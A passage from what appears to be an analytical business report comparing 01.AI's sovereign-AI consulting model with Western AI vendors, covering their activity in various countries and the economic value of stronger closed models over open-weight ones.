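| Amazon | Many developers' models, data tools | Worldwide | Amazon can put its own equipment in the customer's building |

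Mistral, a French company, is probably the closest Western equivalent to 01.AI's sovereign-AI business. It sends engineers to customers, adapts models to their data and installs them locally. Unlike 01.AI, it trains its own models, so a customer can ask the model's developers to fix a fault. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so 01.AI could also install and adapt it.

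Cohere, a Canadian company, has specialised in private installations for years. It designed Command A, a 2025 model, to run on only two chips, which helps customers that have to buy their own server. It published the weights for research, but companies need a contract to use them commercially. Cohere and Mistral can appeal to a government that wants neither an American nor a Chinese supplier. Lee's three ways to sovereign AI don't include paying one of them to install its model.

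Since 2025 Google has offered Gemini on servers in the customer's own data centre, which can run without an internet connection. This also weakens 01.AI's case, because a bank that wants to keep its data on site no longer has to choose an open-weight model. However, the bank cannot copy Gemini's weights, change them freely or keep using them after the contract ends, as it could with DeepSeek's. These limits matter much more to a government that fears American sanctions than to a bank that mainly wants to satisfy its regulator.

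Many customers already keep their data with Microsoft and Amazon, as they do with the Chinese cloud providers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced an ontology for Fabric, its data platform, so Wance will face a similar product from Microsoft too. A company that already uses Fabric could try the ontology without choosing a new supplier or moving its records elsewhere.

### Do Western vendors neglect other countries?

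Lee argues that American companies leave many countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East without help, because their engineers can earn more at home. Palantir's results support the economic part of his argument. Its revenue outside the United States was $376 million in the third quarter of 2026, up about 26% from a year earlier, while its American revenue rose by 119%. In dollars, the American increase was about 14 times as large.

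Fortune (2026) reports that some of Palantir's new customers sign first contracts of $80 million to $96 million. An $80 million contract is worth as much as 27 contracts at 20 million yuan each. A sales manager with few engineers would struggle to justify sending them to Almaty. Weak foreign demand could also explain the difference. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has argued that Europe and Canada are falling behind in adopting AI.

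But even Palantir's slower foreign business earned about ten times as much in three months as 01.AI did in all of 2025. Other Western suppliers are also active in many of the places Lee visits.

| Country | Examples of Western activity |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a local AI company, in 2024; Palantir formed a joint venture with Dubai Holding in 2025 |
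| Saudi Arabia | Amazon and the state-backed company Humain announced plans in 2025 to invest more than $5 billion |
| Singapore | Government agencies use Google's local version of Gemini; Mistral works with the defence ministry's research agencies |
| Japan | Fujitsu sells models it developed with Cohere; Palantir has a joint venture with the insurer Sompo |
| Kenya | Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data-centre project in 2024 |
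| Rwanda | Anthropic signed an agreement on health and education in 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI supplies licences for teachers |

Lee is wrong about the Gulf states, Singapore and Japan, where American companies compete hard for customers. His claim holds up better in Central Asia and most of Africa. The projects in Kenya, Rwanda and Kazakhstan consist of a planned data centre, a government agreement and software licences. None of them involves a team of engineers working at a mining company for six months to connect its accounts to its production records.

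Consultancies could fill that gap without any American AI company opening an office. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC already have staff in many of these countries and train them to install OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. These firms are expensive by local standards, but a mining company may have used one of them for its accounting software for years.

01.AI also struggles to find people for this work. 贝隆 reports that Lee sees staff, not demand, as the company's main limit. He needs engineers who speak English, Arabic or another local language and will fly to the customer. With about 240 employees, 01.AI can serve only a few neglected countries properly, so the total number of such countries matters little to the company for now.

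### How much a better closed model is worth

Lee believes buyers care about the model inside a product about as much as they care about the chip inside an office computer. He puts the gap between Chinese and American models at around six months. If he is right, 01.AI loses little by using open-weight models.

Palantir now makes a similar argument. Sankar said that models as good as the best ones, or weaker, could solve the vast majority of economically valuable problems. L3Harris, an American defence company, used Palantir's software to fine-tune open models on its own data. Taylor said that within two days one of them was beating the leading model L3Harris had used before, at a twentieth of the cost, though these results were preliminary. Nvidia trained its smallest model on internal business data until it beat the company's largest model by a wide margin, and can now retrain it on one chip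 in a couple of hours. Tampa General, a Florida hospital, uses a tuned version of Nvidia's open Nemotron model to keep sensitive data on site.

These examples come from a company that sells the tuning software, and Taylor did not say what the tests measured. The tests probably involved narrow, repetitive tasks for which the customer had many examples. A small tuned model can do very well at sorting fault reports and still be poor at advising a chief executive on an acquisition.

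Customer spending suggests the opposite. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 came mostly from businesses that could have downloaded an open model for free. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that open models handled 13% of companies' everyday AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. However, much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programmers, who notice at once when a model writes worse code. A finance director who receives a weekly list of late payers may never notice which model wrote it. Sankar also treats programming as an exception because, he says, one person's work is the whole process.

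Lee's choices suggest that he thinks models matter. According to a note on the page for his talk *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), he called Moonshot's Kimi K3 "excellent" in July 2026 and said 01.AI would use it in its products. If customers' results did not depend on the model, he would have little reason to adopt a new one, especially one that requires companies above a certain revenue to reach an agreement with its developer.

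A better model matters much more on long tasks, because small errors compound. On a single question, a model that is right 99% of the time is hardly better than one that is right 97% of the time. Over 30 independent steps, the better model finishes without a mistake 74% of the time and the weaker one only 40%. Software that catches mistakes along the way would narrow the gap. An open model is good enough to find one clause in a contract, which takes few steps, but Boss AI's review of a week of management meetings takes many.

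The value of the decision matters too. A stronger model is worth its higher price when

(p₁ − p₂) × v > c₁ − c₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the stronger and weaker models' chances of giving the right answer, v is the value of a right answer, and c₁ and c₂ are what the models cost. Suppose the stronger one costs 100 yuan more per task. For a customer-service reply worth 5 yuan it could never pay for itself. For a decision worth a million yuan, it would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a right answer by just over a hundredth of a percentage point. Lee avoids cheap customer-service work and sells to chief executives who make expensive decisions, so his customers have more reason than most to want the best model.

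01.AI's best reply is that the data, rather than the model, often limits the quality of the answers. If the software has failed to match a customer's complaints with its invoices, a stronger model will reason more carefully about incomplete records but may still miss the problem. An engineer who spends a week correcting the matches could improve the answers more than six months of progress in models. But a customer can get both a stronger model and an engineer's help from Western vendors, because Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic also send engineers.

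The gap in model quality matters less in China, where companies cannot officially buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and 01.AI's rivals use much the same Chinese ones. Abroad, a chief executive can try ChatGPT or Claude before meeting 01.AI's engineers. Some customers will still choose an open-weight model because they want to keep using it whatever the US government decides. To win those who mainly want good answers and can legally send their data to an American cloud, 01.AI needs to show that its engineers and software make up for the weaker model.
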